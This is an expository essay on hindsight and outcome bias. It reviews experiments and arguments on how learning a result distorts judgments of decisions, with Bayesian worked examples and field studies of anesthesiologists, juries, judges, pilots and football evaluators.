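Fischhoff raised anchoring as one possible explanation. Someone who knows that an event happened starts from a probability of 100%, looks for reasons to lower it, and stops too soon. In the simplest version, everyone moves the same fraction of the way from 100% to the estimate they would have given without knowing the ending. The least likely endings should then gain the most percentage points, because those estimates are furthest from 100%. Fischhoff's results do not fit this prediction well. Students who knew no ending gave one outcome of George's therapy a 6.3% chance, and students told that it had happened put it only 6 points higher, a much smaller gain than for the British victory. Unlikely endings did tend to gain more relative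 to their starting odds. Anchoring on a number also doesn't explain why the facts in the story should change in relevance.

The change in relevance makes more sense if people cannot return to their earlier state of mind and instead rebuild their judgment of what was foreseeable from knowledge that the result has altered. Once they connect the result with what they already know, facts that fit it come to mind more easily than facts that point the other way. If this is right, learning the result should change what people think of and remember, as well as the probabilities they give. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who had read this ending misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted it.

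The anchoring and rebuilding accounts make different predictions about someone who never learns the answer to the question they were asked. Suppose a person guesses the populations of several cities and then learns the populations of other cities. They have no correct answer to anchor on, but they now know more about cities in general. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues that tested this kind of situation. It reports that Groß's participants remembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been, even when they had learned only about other objects of the same kind. The participants also became better at estimating new objects. This favours rebuilding over anchoring, at least for remembered guesses about quantities.

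Hindsight bias may be partly a side effect of learning. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff attributes the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their view of the world. Studying a failed operation might make an evaluator better at predicting how the next one will go, but worse at judging what the surgeon could have known beforehand.

In another account of hindsight bias, an unexpected result prompts people to look for an explanation. If they find a coherent one, the result begins to seem inevitable; otherwise it remains surprising. If so, surprising results should increase hindsight bias only when people manage to explain them, and Roese and Vohs cite a number of studies that fit this pattern. People also showed more hindsight bias after giving two explanations for what happened than after giving ten, apparently because the effort of finding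 ten made the result seem less certain.

This process can easily lead people to fault the person who made the choice. People tend to think first of explanations that involve someone's deliberate action, and thoughts about what might have been often supply one. For example, "If he had refused the operation, he would be alive" identifies his choice as the cause of his death. Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts increase hindsight bias when they provide a satisfying explanation, even though they also mention another possible outcome, which might seem likely to reduce the bias.

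These processes can work together. Roese and Vohs link updated knowledge mainly to misremembering earlier forecasts, and explanation mainly to seeing the outcome as inevitable. That would make explanation more important for an evaluator who made no forecast. However, Fischhoff's students had made no forecasts either, and which facts they thought mattered still changed with the ending.

### From judged risk to blame

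Baron and Hershey described two ways an outcome can affect a verdict. It can change how probable the outcome seems to have been, which then changes the verdict, or it can change the verdict directly. Their experiments concerned the direct effect. They thought hindsight bias was likely to distort verdicts too, but noted that nobody had yet shown this.

A distorted probability is more likely to change an evaluator's verdict when the decision was close. The 55-year-old man could expect ten more years without a bypass operation, and an operation with probability q of killing him offers an average of (1 − q) × 15 years. On life expectancy alone, he should refuse only if q is above one third. If an evaluator doubles the odds of death after learning that he died, as Fischhoff's students did on average, the risk rises from 8% to about 15%. The operation still offers about 12.8 years, so his choice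 would still not look like a mistake. But if another patient's aims made 10% the highest acceptable risk, the same shift would make choosing the operation look like a mistake.

People who judge real decisions seldom calculate a threshold like this. They are more likely to ask whether the chooser was negligent, that is, whether they should have known about a substantial risk. If the risk seems larger after the harm, a chooser who took no precautions seems to have overlooked something obvious, and people blame the chooser for it. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, found evidence for this sequence when one group of people judged the good outcome and another judged the bad one. Differences in how probable the harm seemed could explain differences in judged negligence, which in turn accounted for the effect of the outcome on moral judgments.

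*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants, that tested the sequence in more detail. In the main story, Ms. Russel owns a strawberry farm and houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

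In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. Those whose version included the flood rated a flood as more probable (d = 0.66) and thought Ms. Russel had worse reasons for not expecting one (d = 0.78). They also considered her more negligent (d = 0.61), more blameworthy (d = 0.70) and much more deserving of punishment (d = 1.18).

Some of the rise in the estimated probability could be reasonable. The story gives no odds, so a flood is some evidence that the river was more dangerous than it looked. The lower opinion of Ms. Russel's reasons is harder to justify, because both groups read the same account of what she knew.

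To find out whether people would defend the difference, Kneer and Skoczeń showed another 84 people both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% gave the two farmers the same probabilities, counting answers within five points as the same because the slider was hard to set precisely. Most also judged the farmers equally negligent and equally blameworthy, but only 49% assigned them the same punishment. So most people do not seem to think that a flood should change their estimate of how likely it was, and those who raise the estimate after reading only one version are making an error by their own standards. But seeing the cases together may also have encouraged people to give matching answers just to be consistent.

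### How much of the effect passes through judged risk

Kneer and Skoczeń estimated the size of the path in two ways. The first was mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the link between the outcome and blame disappears after accounting for people's answers to other questions. Once they accounted for answers about Ms. Russel's apparent reasons and her negligence, the remaining effect of the outcome on blame was too small to distinguish from chance. The path explained only about a third of the effect on punishment. A second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection while testing a repaired car, gave similar results. In that story, about three quarters of the effect on punishment did not run through the path.

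These estimates rely on correlations between answers. Someone who already blamed Ms. Russel might have given a higher probability to justify that blame, and the analysis could not easily distinguish this from a higher probability leading them to blame her. Everyone also answered the probability questions first, which may have encouraged them to give matching answers about blame.

The second method changed the judged risk directly by telling participants that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. If the outcome affects blame only through the judged risk, holding that risk constant should remove the effect. The table compares the effect of the outcome (d) with and without the expert, and includes the same test with the speeding driver.

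| Story | Judgment | No expert | Expert states the risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Blame | 0.70 | 0.38 | 46% |
| Flood | Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 | 47% |
| Speeding driver | Blame | 0.52 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Speeding driver | Punishment | 1.45 | 1.12 | 23% |

Fixing the risk reduced the effect on blame by a quarter to a half, far less than the mediation analysis implied. These estimates are rough because they come from comparing separate groups of modest size. But the outcome still had a statistically significant effect on blame in both stories, so it probably doesn't affect blame only by changing judged risk.

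Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure removed the effect on negligence, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the flood story, the remaining effect was 0.28, and with 169 participants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.6. More than half of the participants also put the probability of a flood above 5% after reading the expert's figure. They did so to about the same extent whichever ending they had read, so this was not hindsight bias, but it shows that people do not always accept the odds they are given. Evaluators who read that an operation carries an 8% risk may not accept that figure either.

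Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They should have known better*, found a similar difference between blame and punishment when they asked people to judge a driver. The outcome affected blame only fairly slightly, mostly by changing how negligent the driver seemed. Punishment depended heavily on both negligence and the outcome, and most people assigned severe punishment only when the driver had been negligent and the result was bad.

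The wording of the question therefore affects how the outcome influences whether people call a choice a mistake. If the question is what the chooser should have known, the outcome influences their answer mainly by distorting their estimate of the risk. If they answer as though the question were what the chooser deserves, much of the outcome's effect is direct and would remain even if they estimated the risk correctly.

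## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

Some of the people who blamed Ms. Russel more after the flood may have reasoned well. She had dealt with the river in earlier years, so the flood was some evidence that she had seen warning signs the story left out. Outside experiments, people judging a decision rarely know everything that the person who made it knew, and the outcome can help them infer what they're missing.

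### Actor, judge and joint information

Baron and Hershey sort information about a decision's possible outcomes by who has it. Actor information is available only to the chooser, judge information only to the evaluator, and joint information to both. In the bypass case, the 8% risk is joint information and the man's death is judge information. If his physician also saw an alarming scan and never mentioned it, the scan is actor information.

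Information that only the judge has, such as the outcome, has no direct bearing on the quality of a decision, because the chooser could not have used it. But it can be a clue to what the chooser knew, and sometimes there is little other evidence. Baron and Hershey mention space-shuttle accidents, which people reasonably suspect resulted from bad decisions, and note that we seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well.

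However, the outcome is not evidence of the chooser's aims. The man's death does not show how much he valued five more years of life against the risk of dying next month.

Outcomes are most useful as evidence when the chooser knew far more than the evaluator, especially if the chooser has a motive to hide what they knew. A physician facing a complaint may claim that the scan looked normal, but cannot deny that the patient died.

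Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, extended the point to information that the chooser should have had. A physician who never ordered a scan knew no more about the patient's arteries than the evaluator does, but the patient's death may be a sign that the physician failed to check them. The mistake would then be the earlier choice to skip the scan, which an evaluator can judge by what the physician knew at the time.

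Hershey and Baron criticised research that had treated judgment by outcomes as a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a decision with a bad result must have been bad. That argument is invalid, since good decisions sometimes turn out badly too. But if bad results are more common after bad decisions than after good ones, a bad result does make it more likely that the decision was bad.

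### How much one failure shows

Suppose that half of all surgeons are careful and 5% of their operations fail, while the other half are careless and 20% of theirs fail. An operation has just failed, and the evaluator knows nothing else about the surgeon. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the surgeon is careless:

P(careless | failure) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.100 / 0.125 = 0.80.

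If careless surgeons perform 500 operations and 100 fail, while careful surgeons perform 500 and 25 fail, then careless surgeons account for 100 of the 125 failures. One failure therefore raises the chance that the surgeon was careless from 50% to 80%. A success lowers it only to about 46%, because careless surgeons perform 400 of the 875 successful operations.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result after a bad decision divided by its probability after a good one. Here it is 0.20/0.05 = 4, so a failure multiplies the odds of carelessness by four. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) uses this ratio to work out how much weight a result deserves. Carelessness may still be unlikely after a failure. If only one surgeon in ten were careless, a failure would raise the odds of carelessness from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.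 The ratio can also fall below one. If careful surgeons accept the sickest patients, their operations may fail more often than careless surgeons' do, and a failure would then be evidence that the surgeon was careful.

Wittlin separates establishing the facts of a decision from judging the decision given those facts. The result can help only with establishing the facts, so it matters less as the evaluator learns more. Suppose that the surgeon's notes record every safety check and that 90% of careful surgeons but only 10% of careless ones keep such notes. The chance of carelessness is then 10% before the evaluator hears the result. A video of the operation might reduce it to 1%.

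| What the evaluator knows about the surgeon | Chance of carelessness before hearing the result | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averages | 50% | 80% | 46% |
| The notes record every safety check | 10% | 31% | 9% |
| A video shows what looks like careful work | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Everything the surgeon knew and did, all of it careful | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the odds start at zero, so they stay at zero when the failure multiplies them by four. If K stands for everything the surgeon knew and did, and o for the outcome, then P(careless | K, o) = P(careless | K). Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, describes outcome information as a proxy for what the chooser knew, which adds nothing once the evaluator has learned what the chooser knew in some other way.

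Wittlin points out that when a choice depended on estimating a risk, two things must hold for the outcome to be evidence of a mistake. The outcome must suggest that the estimate was wrong, and the estimate's being wrong must suggest that it was unreasonable. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance of rain for a day that stays dry. If the weather did something no meteorologist could have foreseen, the dry day is no evidence against the forecaster. If the evaluator doesn't know why it stayed dry, the dry day is some evidence, though probably weak, because a good forecaster's "80%" days are dry one time in five.

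An evaluator can reason perfectly in this way from limited information and still produce labels that depend on luck. Suppose the evaluator knows only the averages and records a mistake whenever carelessness is more likely than not. Of the 1,000 operations, this evaluator labels all 125 failures as mistakes and all 875 successes as sound. The labels are correct in 575 cases, compared with the 500 expected from tossing a coin, but the evaluator wrongly faults 25 careful surgeons and clears 400 careless ones.

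### Hedden's defence of hindsight bias

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that what psychologists call hindsight bias is often rational. Roese and Vohs hold the more common view that it prevents people from judging past events soundly.

Hedden's definition does not assume that anyone overestimates anything. Let H be the claim that an event happens, such as a train derailing, and let S be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the chooser's evidence supported H beforehand. On one version of the definition, a person shows hindsight bias if learning H raises the value they expect S to have:

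E(S | H) > E(S).

Hedden gives two reasons why knowing the outcome should often change how we judge a decision. One is that the outcome is evidence of what the decision-maker knew. Jurors in an experiment may read pages of testimony about a dangerous stretch of track, but a long-serving railway employee has seen and heard things that no briefing can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment makes it more likely that the employee's evidence pointed towards one. This inference can fail, for example when someone has been planting misleading evidence. Baron and Hershey also accept that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew.

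The other reason applies even if the evaluator has all the chooser's evidence, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports, and the outcome can help them work it out. In Hedden's example, you have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but you have forgotten how to do one step of the statistical analysis. Depending on how you do that step, the analysis gives an exposed person either a 0.999 or a 0.001 chance of developing the cancer. You think each figure is equally likely to be correct, and then you learn that an exposed person did develop the cancer. Hedden concludes that you should become more confident in the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, your confidence in it should rise from 50% to 99.9%, and the average of the two figures, weighted by your confidence in each, should rise from 0.5 to about 0.998.

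Hedden supports this with the fact from probability theory that if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. Most philosophers who have written on the subject think that learning that your evidence strongly supports a hypothesis H should often make you more confident of H. It follows that learning that H is true should make you more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

One objection is that a perfectly rational person would already know what any body of evidence supports, so only an imperfect reasoner could learn this from a result. Hedden answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem, then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make subtle logical errors without noticing. She happens to be immune, but it would be unreasonable for her to be certain of that or of the theorem. Hedden does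 not consider this argument conclusive. But real evaluators are often unsure what the evidence supports, and their best response to that uncertainty does not depend on what a perfect reasoner would do.

*Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to people's memories of their own forecasts. It argues that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure what they predicted should raise their estimate of that prediction once the event happens. Suppose you cannot remember whether you gave an event an 80% or a 20% chance, both seem equally likely, and your forecasts are usually accurate. After the event, there is an 80% chance that you said 80%, so your best estimate of your forecast rises from 50% to 68%. One commenter objected that this presents a new probability as the old one. I don't think it does, because the calculation estimates the forecast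 you made and have forgotten. If you had written the forecast down, the event should not change your estimate of it.

Hedden calls the defence partial. People may change their estimates more than the evidence warrants, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. The argument shows which way an estimate should often move, but not how far, so it cannot show that the shifts psychologists have measured are the right size.

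### Testing the defence against the experiments

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) replies that psychologists already recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument and use them to design and interpret experiments. It concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. This reply works better for some experiments than for others.

Fischhoff's experiments rule out only part of the defence. When students who had been told an ending estimated the answers of others who had read the same passage without it, the others had no extra evidence for the ending to reveal. But a student who was unsure what 150 words about the Gurkas supported might have taken a British victory as a hint. True hints should make estimates more accurate on average, yet the students' estimates were too high. However, most of the endings were false, and a false hint would mislead even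 a perfectly rational student who believed it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift was unreasonable.

Some of the shift may also come from how people understand the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first answered under hindsight instructions gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85%. When the researchers then asked for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias, although the participants still knew the outcome. Fischhoff's students did not set the ending aside when he told them to disregard it, so people's ability to do this seems to vary with the task or the wording.

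Experiments that state the odds are a much better test. In Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, the chooser had no private evidence, and the stated odds showed exactly how strongly the evidence supported a win. Evaluators could learn nothing about either from a loss, yet they still gave lower ratings after one. This doesn't refute Hedden, who defends changes in estimated probability, not changes in ratings when the probability is fixed. But his defence cannot justify every effect of outcomes on verdicts.

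Sanchirico doubts that all of Baron and Hershey's controls worked. Students who knew the surgical statistics may still have imagined that the physician had examined this particular patient and noticed something. In the two-deck card experiment, many students apparently did not understand the probabilities. They might have supposed that their classmate did, which would make it reasonable to trust a winner more. Sanchirico accepts that one experiment, presumably the one with the roulette gambles, had adequate controls. Sanchirico calls it the fourth experiment, but criticises the fourth earlier in the same footnote.

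Sanchirico still wonders whether students in that experiment who called a decision "good" partly meant that it had turned out well. Baron and Hershey had considered this possibility and argued that students who thought outcomes irrelevant must have understood the question as intended. Those students showed the bias too, but they gave that opinion about medical cases, not about the gambles.

In Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding outcome bias* (2019), participants acting as principals judged how much effort another person had made and could punish that person. The principals could see exactly how much effort the person had made, so the result gave them no further information about it, but luck still biased their judgments.

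Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with an expert witness give a rough idea of how much of an outcome's effect on blame inference could explain when the odds are unknown. Part of the effect disappeared when the expert stated the risk, and that part could have been reasonable inference, hindsight bias or a mixture. The part that remained is harder to defend as inference about the risk, even for participants who doubted the expert's figure. Baron and Hershey argue that such doubt doesn't excuse a biased verdict unless the evaluator has a good reason to doubt the figure.

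### Blame, punishment and compensation

An evaluator who knows everything the chooser knew may still have reasons to consider the outcome when judging something other than the quality of the decision. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Baron and Hershey do not count this as outcome bias, because a question about responsibility may be about how much blame or punishment is appropriate.

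Punishing people more for worse results can be a sensible general policy. Courts and employers often cannot find out what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent that person was. Baron and Hershey add that a simple rule of punishing by results may set a clearer precedent, even when the facts are known. They compare this argument to the utilitarian one for punishing the innocent, which justifies a penalty by its effect on other people rather than by what the punished person did.

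This case for punishing by results is weaker when conduct is easy to observe. Brownback and Kuhn found that outcome bias made incentives less effective at encouraging effort. People gain less by working harder if bad luck can get them punished anyway. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* argues that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but that people should judge a choice by its expected value at the time if they already know a lot about the options or if several rounds of trial and error aren't feasible.

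Suppose two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Many people think this driver deserves more blame, even though the other would have killed the child in the same position. Philosophers disagree about whether luck can affect what a person deserves, a problem known as moral luck. Both sides can accept that the two decisions to drive were equally bad, so we can judge the decisions without settling that dispute.

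Compensation can be separate from fault, so paying it does not imply that anyone chose badly. If a patient dies in a well-chosen operation, someone has to bear the cost of supporting the family, and a hospital or an insurer may be better able to pay than a widow.

A person who says that an operation "was a mistake" may mean that the surgeon reasoned badly, that the surgeon should face consequences, or that they wish it had not happened. Only the first is a judgment about the quality of the decision. Anyone collecting mistake labels therefore needs to ask separately about the decision and about what should happen to the person who made it.

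### Separating inference from bias

Suppose a hospital reviewer rates a surgeon's decision poorly after the patient dies. The reviewer may have correctly inferred that the surgeon overlooked something, may have been swayed by the death itself, or both. Lawyers disagree over a similar question about outcome evidence in court. According to *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023), opponents of such evidence think hindsight bias distorts people's estimates, while supporters think people properly update the probability of fault.

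Even if two reviewers rated each of many files, with only one of them knowing the outcome, the difference in their ratings would combine bias with any reasonable inference from the outcome. To isolate the bias, an experimenter has to assign outcomes at random and give reviewers all the information the decision-maker had, so that the outcome can't reveal any more of it.

If evaluators know less than the chooser, the experimenter needs to calculate how far the outcome would shift a rational evaluator's judgement. Sanchirico proposes doing this with two urns of 100 balls, one with 75 red and 25 black and the other with the reverse. A coin toss selects an urn. Group 1 sees one ball drawn from it, while Group 2 knows that Group 1 has seen a ball but doesn't know its colour. Group 1 should give the mostly red urn a 75% chance if the ball was red and a 25% chance if it was black. Group 2 should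 think Group 1 is equally likely to hold either belief.

The experimenter puts the ball back and draws another in front of everyone. Suppose it is red. Group 2 should now think there is a 75% chance that the urn is mostly red, so the chance that Group 1's private ball was red is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Group 2 should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that Group 1 already favoured the mostly red urn from 50% to 62.5%. A higher estimate gives the outcome too much weight, and a lower one gives it too little. Sanchirico warns that people may make both errors at once. If they neglect the reasonable inference, hindsight bias may offset that neglect, and removing only the bias would then make their verdicts less accurate.

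A third group could see both balls. Its members would know what Group 1 had seen, so the second ball should not change their view of what Group 1 believed, and any change would be bias.

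## Verdicts by professionals and institutions

Unlike the students who rated imaginary surgeons, hospital reviewers and judges know the field, may lose money or reputation by judging badly, and, in court, must by law ignore what the defendant could not have known. Any of these differences might make them less sensitive to outcomes. Experimenters can test this by changing only the result of a decision, as Baron and Hershey did, but researchers who study real decisions have to look for cases where luck determined the result.

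### Anesthesiologists

In 1985, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a study of closed malpractice claims to find out what causes injuries under anesthesia. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the project depended on independent reviewers to decide whether care had been substandard. Its investigators therefore tested the reviewers for bias.

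In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anesthesiologists who did not know the study's purpose. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

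The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when a temporary injury replaced a permanent one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. Every patient in the study had come to some harm, so these figures don't show how the same reviewers would have rated the care if nothing had gone wrong.

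Some of the shift may be reasonable inference. The reviewers read short abstracts and had no reason to suspect that the researchers had invented half of the injuries. They might, for example, have inferred from a permanent injury that the patient had gone without oxygen for longer than the abstract implied. The experiment can't separate this inference from bias, but in either case the reviewers judged identical care differently depending on the injury.

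Reviewers can agree with one another even when knowing the outcome has shifted all their judgments. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 mishaps and agreed much more than chance would explain on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. Their type of practice, years of experience and previous work as reviewers did not seem to affect how far they agreed. This agreement suggests that careless or eccentric reviewing was not a major problem. It is not evidence that the reviewers ignored the outcomes, because knowing that a patient died can push everyone on a panel towards the same verdict.

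### Negligence in court

American negligence law requires a court to judge conduct by what the defendant knew before the injury. Lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which does not include the actual outcome. Under the formula, a defendant who took no precautions was negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of preventing an injury, P is its probability and L is the loss it would cause.

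Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply this rule after the harm has happened. They played 76 Stanford students a roughly 30-minute recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Some students heard a planning committee discuss whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, when ice or debris might catch under it and dam the river. The others heard a trial. The city had decided against hiring an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

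An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The instructions stated this threshold, so the students only had to estimate the probability. The same witnesses testified in both versions. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. Two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats broke loose in winter.

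Six of the 25 students at the committee hearing (24%) would have hired an operator, while 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned roughly half of the students at the trial about hindsight, but they were just as likely as the others to hold the city liable.

The probability estimates differed less than the verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski's figures imply an average estimate of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. That difference would hardly matter in most decisions, but these averages fell on either side of the 10% threshold. The students may also have decided first whether to blame the city and then chosen a number on the matching side of 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out.

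With so few students, the true difference between hearing and trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The format may have contributed to the difference, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the students at the hearing may have been the biased ones, because people may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. The source of the error makes little difference to the city, which made the choice that three quarters of people recommended beforehand and most people called negligent afterwards.

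These students answered alone rather than deliberating together as real jurors do. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that most lawsuits settle before trial, so the outcomes of those suits depend largely on lawyers and clients who review the merits individually. They also cite a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults called for jury service considered a suit against police officers for an illegal search. Both groups were more sympathetic to the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had uncovered damning evidence, although what the police find has no bearing on whether a search was legal.

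Judges may be less susceptible to hindsight bias than juries, as the economist Kip Viscusi concluded in 1998, but they are not immune. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) found the bias among 167 federal magistrate judges. Learning the result of an appeal changed the judges' view of which result had been most likely. Courts also decide what to do with outcome information "in a scattershot fashion", as Wittlin puts it, so judges have no consistent rule to follow.

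### Pilots

*Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which Martins and colleagues asked 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments to judge four decisions. In one, a pilot arrives with minimum fuel because the forecast is clear, and either lands safely or meets unexpected bad weather and has to abandon the first approach. In another, a pilot lands in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions, and either stops safely or overshoots the runway. The other two decisions were to fly above clouds to save fuel and to continue an approach through heavy rain.

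After a good outcome, the pilots rated the decisions as better and less risky, and said they would be more likely to make the same choice. Both pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command and those with fewer showed the effect. There was no sign of a large benefit from experience, but the sample of 60 was too small to rule out a moderate one. The scenarios did not state the odds of bad weather, so some of the change in perceived risk could have come from participants inferring those odds from the weather that the pilot in the scenario met.

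*Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study by Walmsley and Gilbey that included a third kind of ending, the close call. In the study, 142 pilots read about other pilots who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. Some of these flights were uneventful. In others, the pilot accidentally flew into cloud and either turned back safely or crashed. The participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those whose flights were uneventful, although all had taken off in the same conditions. They judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights.

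Walmsley points out that a pilot who enters cloud and gets out again may have needed a good deal of luck. Such a close call provides a warning that an uneventful flight doesn't, yet evaluators seem to have given more weight to the fact that both flights landed safely. Most of the pilots in the study flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so the result may not apply to airline crews.

The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey, in which pilots judged decisions much more harshly after a crash than after an uneventful flight, even though the information available before take-off was the same. The crashes apparently caused the difference, since pilots who read about a safe flight and pilots who read no ending both gave roughly neutral ratings on average.

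### Evaluators who pay to punish

None of these evaluators lost anything by rating unfairly, but Brownback and Kuhn made punishment cost money. In their game, a principal wins $6 if a die shows one of her winning numbers. She begins with one number, and another player, the agent, can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She sees how many he bought, which measures his effort, and can then take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar. The players change partners after every round, so she gains nothing by punishing him to influence his later choices.

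Principals took an average of about $1.50 from agents after a loss and $0.50 after a win. Part of this gap is fair, because agents who bought more numbers won more often. Among agents who had bought the same quantity of numbers, a win reduced the punishment by $0.67. Each extra number bought reduced it by $0.36, so a win helped the agent almost as much as buying two more numbers. The bias appeared no matter how many numbers the agent had bought, but it was smaller when the agent had bought three or four.

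A principal who has just missed out on $6 may punish out of disappointment, or because she resents being poorer than the agent. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited 99 outsiders online who had no stake in the roll and who also paid for any punishment with their own money. Luck influenced the outsiders as much as it had influenced the principals, relative to the weight each group gave to effort.

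Having to pay to punish discourages people from punishing casually, but it does not reward them for being right. Brownback and Kuhn tested a reward for accuracy with another 100 people. Each saw an agent's purchases and luck in one round and guessed the agent's average number of purchases over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the truth could earn $1. The table shows how many standard deviations effort would have to change to have the same effect as luck.

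| Evaluators | What they decided | Effect of good luck | Equivalent rise in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Punishment | $0.67 less | 1.4 |
| Outsiders | Punishment | $0.28 less | 1.4 |
| Outsiders with a reward for accuracy | Guess of average purchases | 0.16 purchases more | 0.25 |

Paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect, but luck affected their guesses far less than it affected punishments. This difference may be due more to the question people were asked than to the payment. Kneer and Skoczeń paid no one for accuracy and also found that outcomes affected punishment more than other judgments.

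The principals made little effort to avoid outcome bias. When Brownback and Kuhn let them choose whether to see the roll before deciding on the punishment, nearly 90% looked if looking was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents.

### Football

Evaluators in professional football know the game well and make decisions that affect careers, and many results depend on a few centimetres. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied shots that hit the goalpost, comparing those that went in with those from similar positions on the pitch that did not. They studied more than 13,000 shots, according to their article for The Conversation.

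This comparison isolates luck only if the players who scored did not play better than those who missed. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that the researchers found no significant difference in average performance between the two groups. The scorers still received higher ratings from journalists and fans, and their coaches gave them significantly more playing time in the next match. A lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and when the player was not yet established in the team.

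Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez (2019), in *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, examined the ratings that reporters for a football website gave to 1,157 players in 43 matches decided by penalty shoot-outs. A shoot-out settles a match that is level after normal and extra time, and earlier research suggested that its winner is unrelated to how the teams played during the match. Players on the winning side still received higher ratings. The difference remained after the researchers excluded everyone who had taken part in the shoot-out, so performance in the penalties could not explain it.

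Coaches judge their own players in a similar way. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings after narrow wins and narrow losses. The comparison assumes that teams play about equally well in both cases, so a sudden difference in ratings must come from the result. Ratings dropped sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger for the best players and when the objective measures available to the coach gave a less complete picture of performance.

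In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied dismissals of football coaches in the top leagues of England, Spain, Italy, France and Germany over five seasons. They measured a coach's luck by how many of the opponents' key players were injured, because a coach isn't responsible for those injuries, whereas injuries to the coach's own players might reflect poor training or selection. Clubs were more likely to dismiss coaches who had been unlucky by this measure. Luck had a larger effect when the team was below its target for the season or in danger of relegation, and bad luck accounted for most of that increase.

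A club may dismiss an unlucky coach to appease angry supporters, without believing that the coach is bad. A manager may pick the scorer of a lucky goal because the player now seems more confident. Dismissals and team selections therefore show that luck has consequences, but they are less direct evidence of what the decision-makers believed than the reporters' ratings are of what the reporters believed. However, those ratings concern how well someone played, not whether a particular choice was a mistake.

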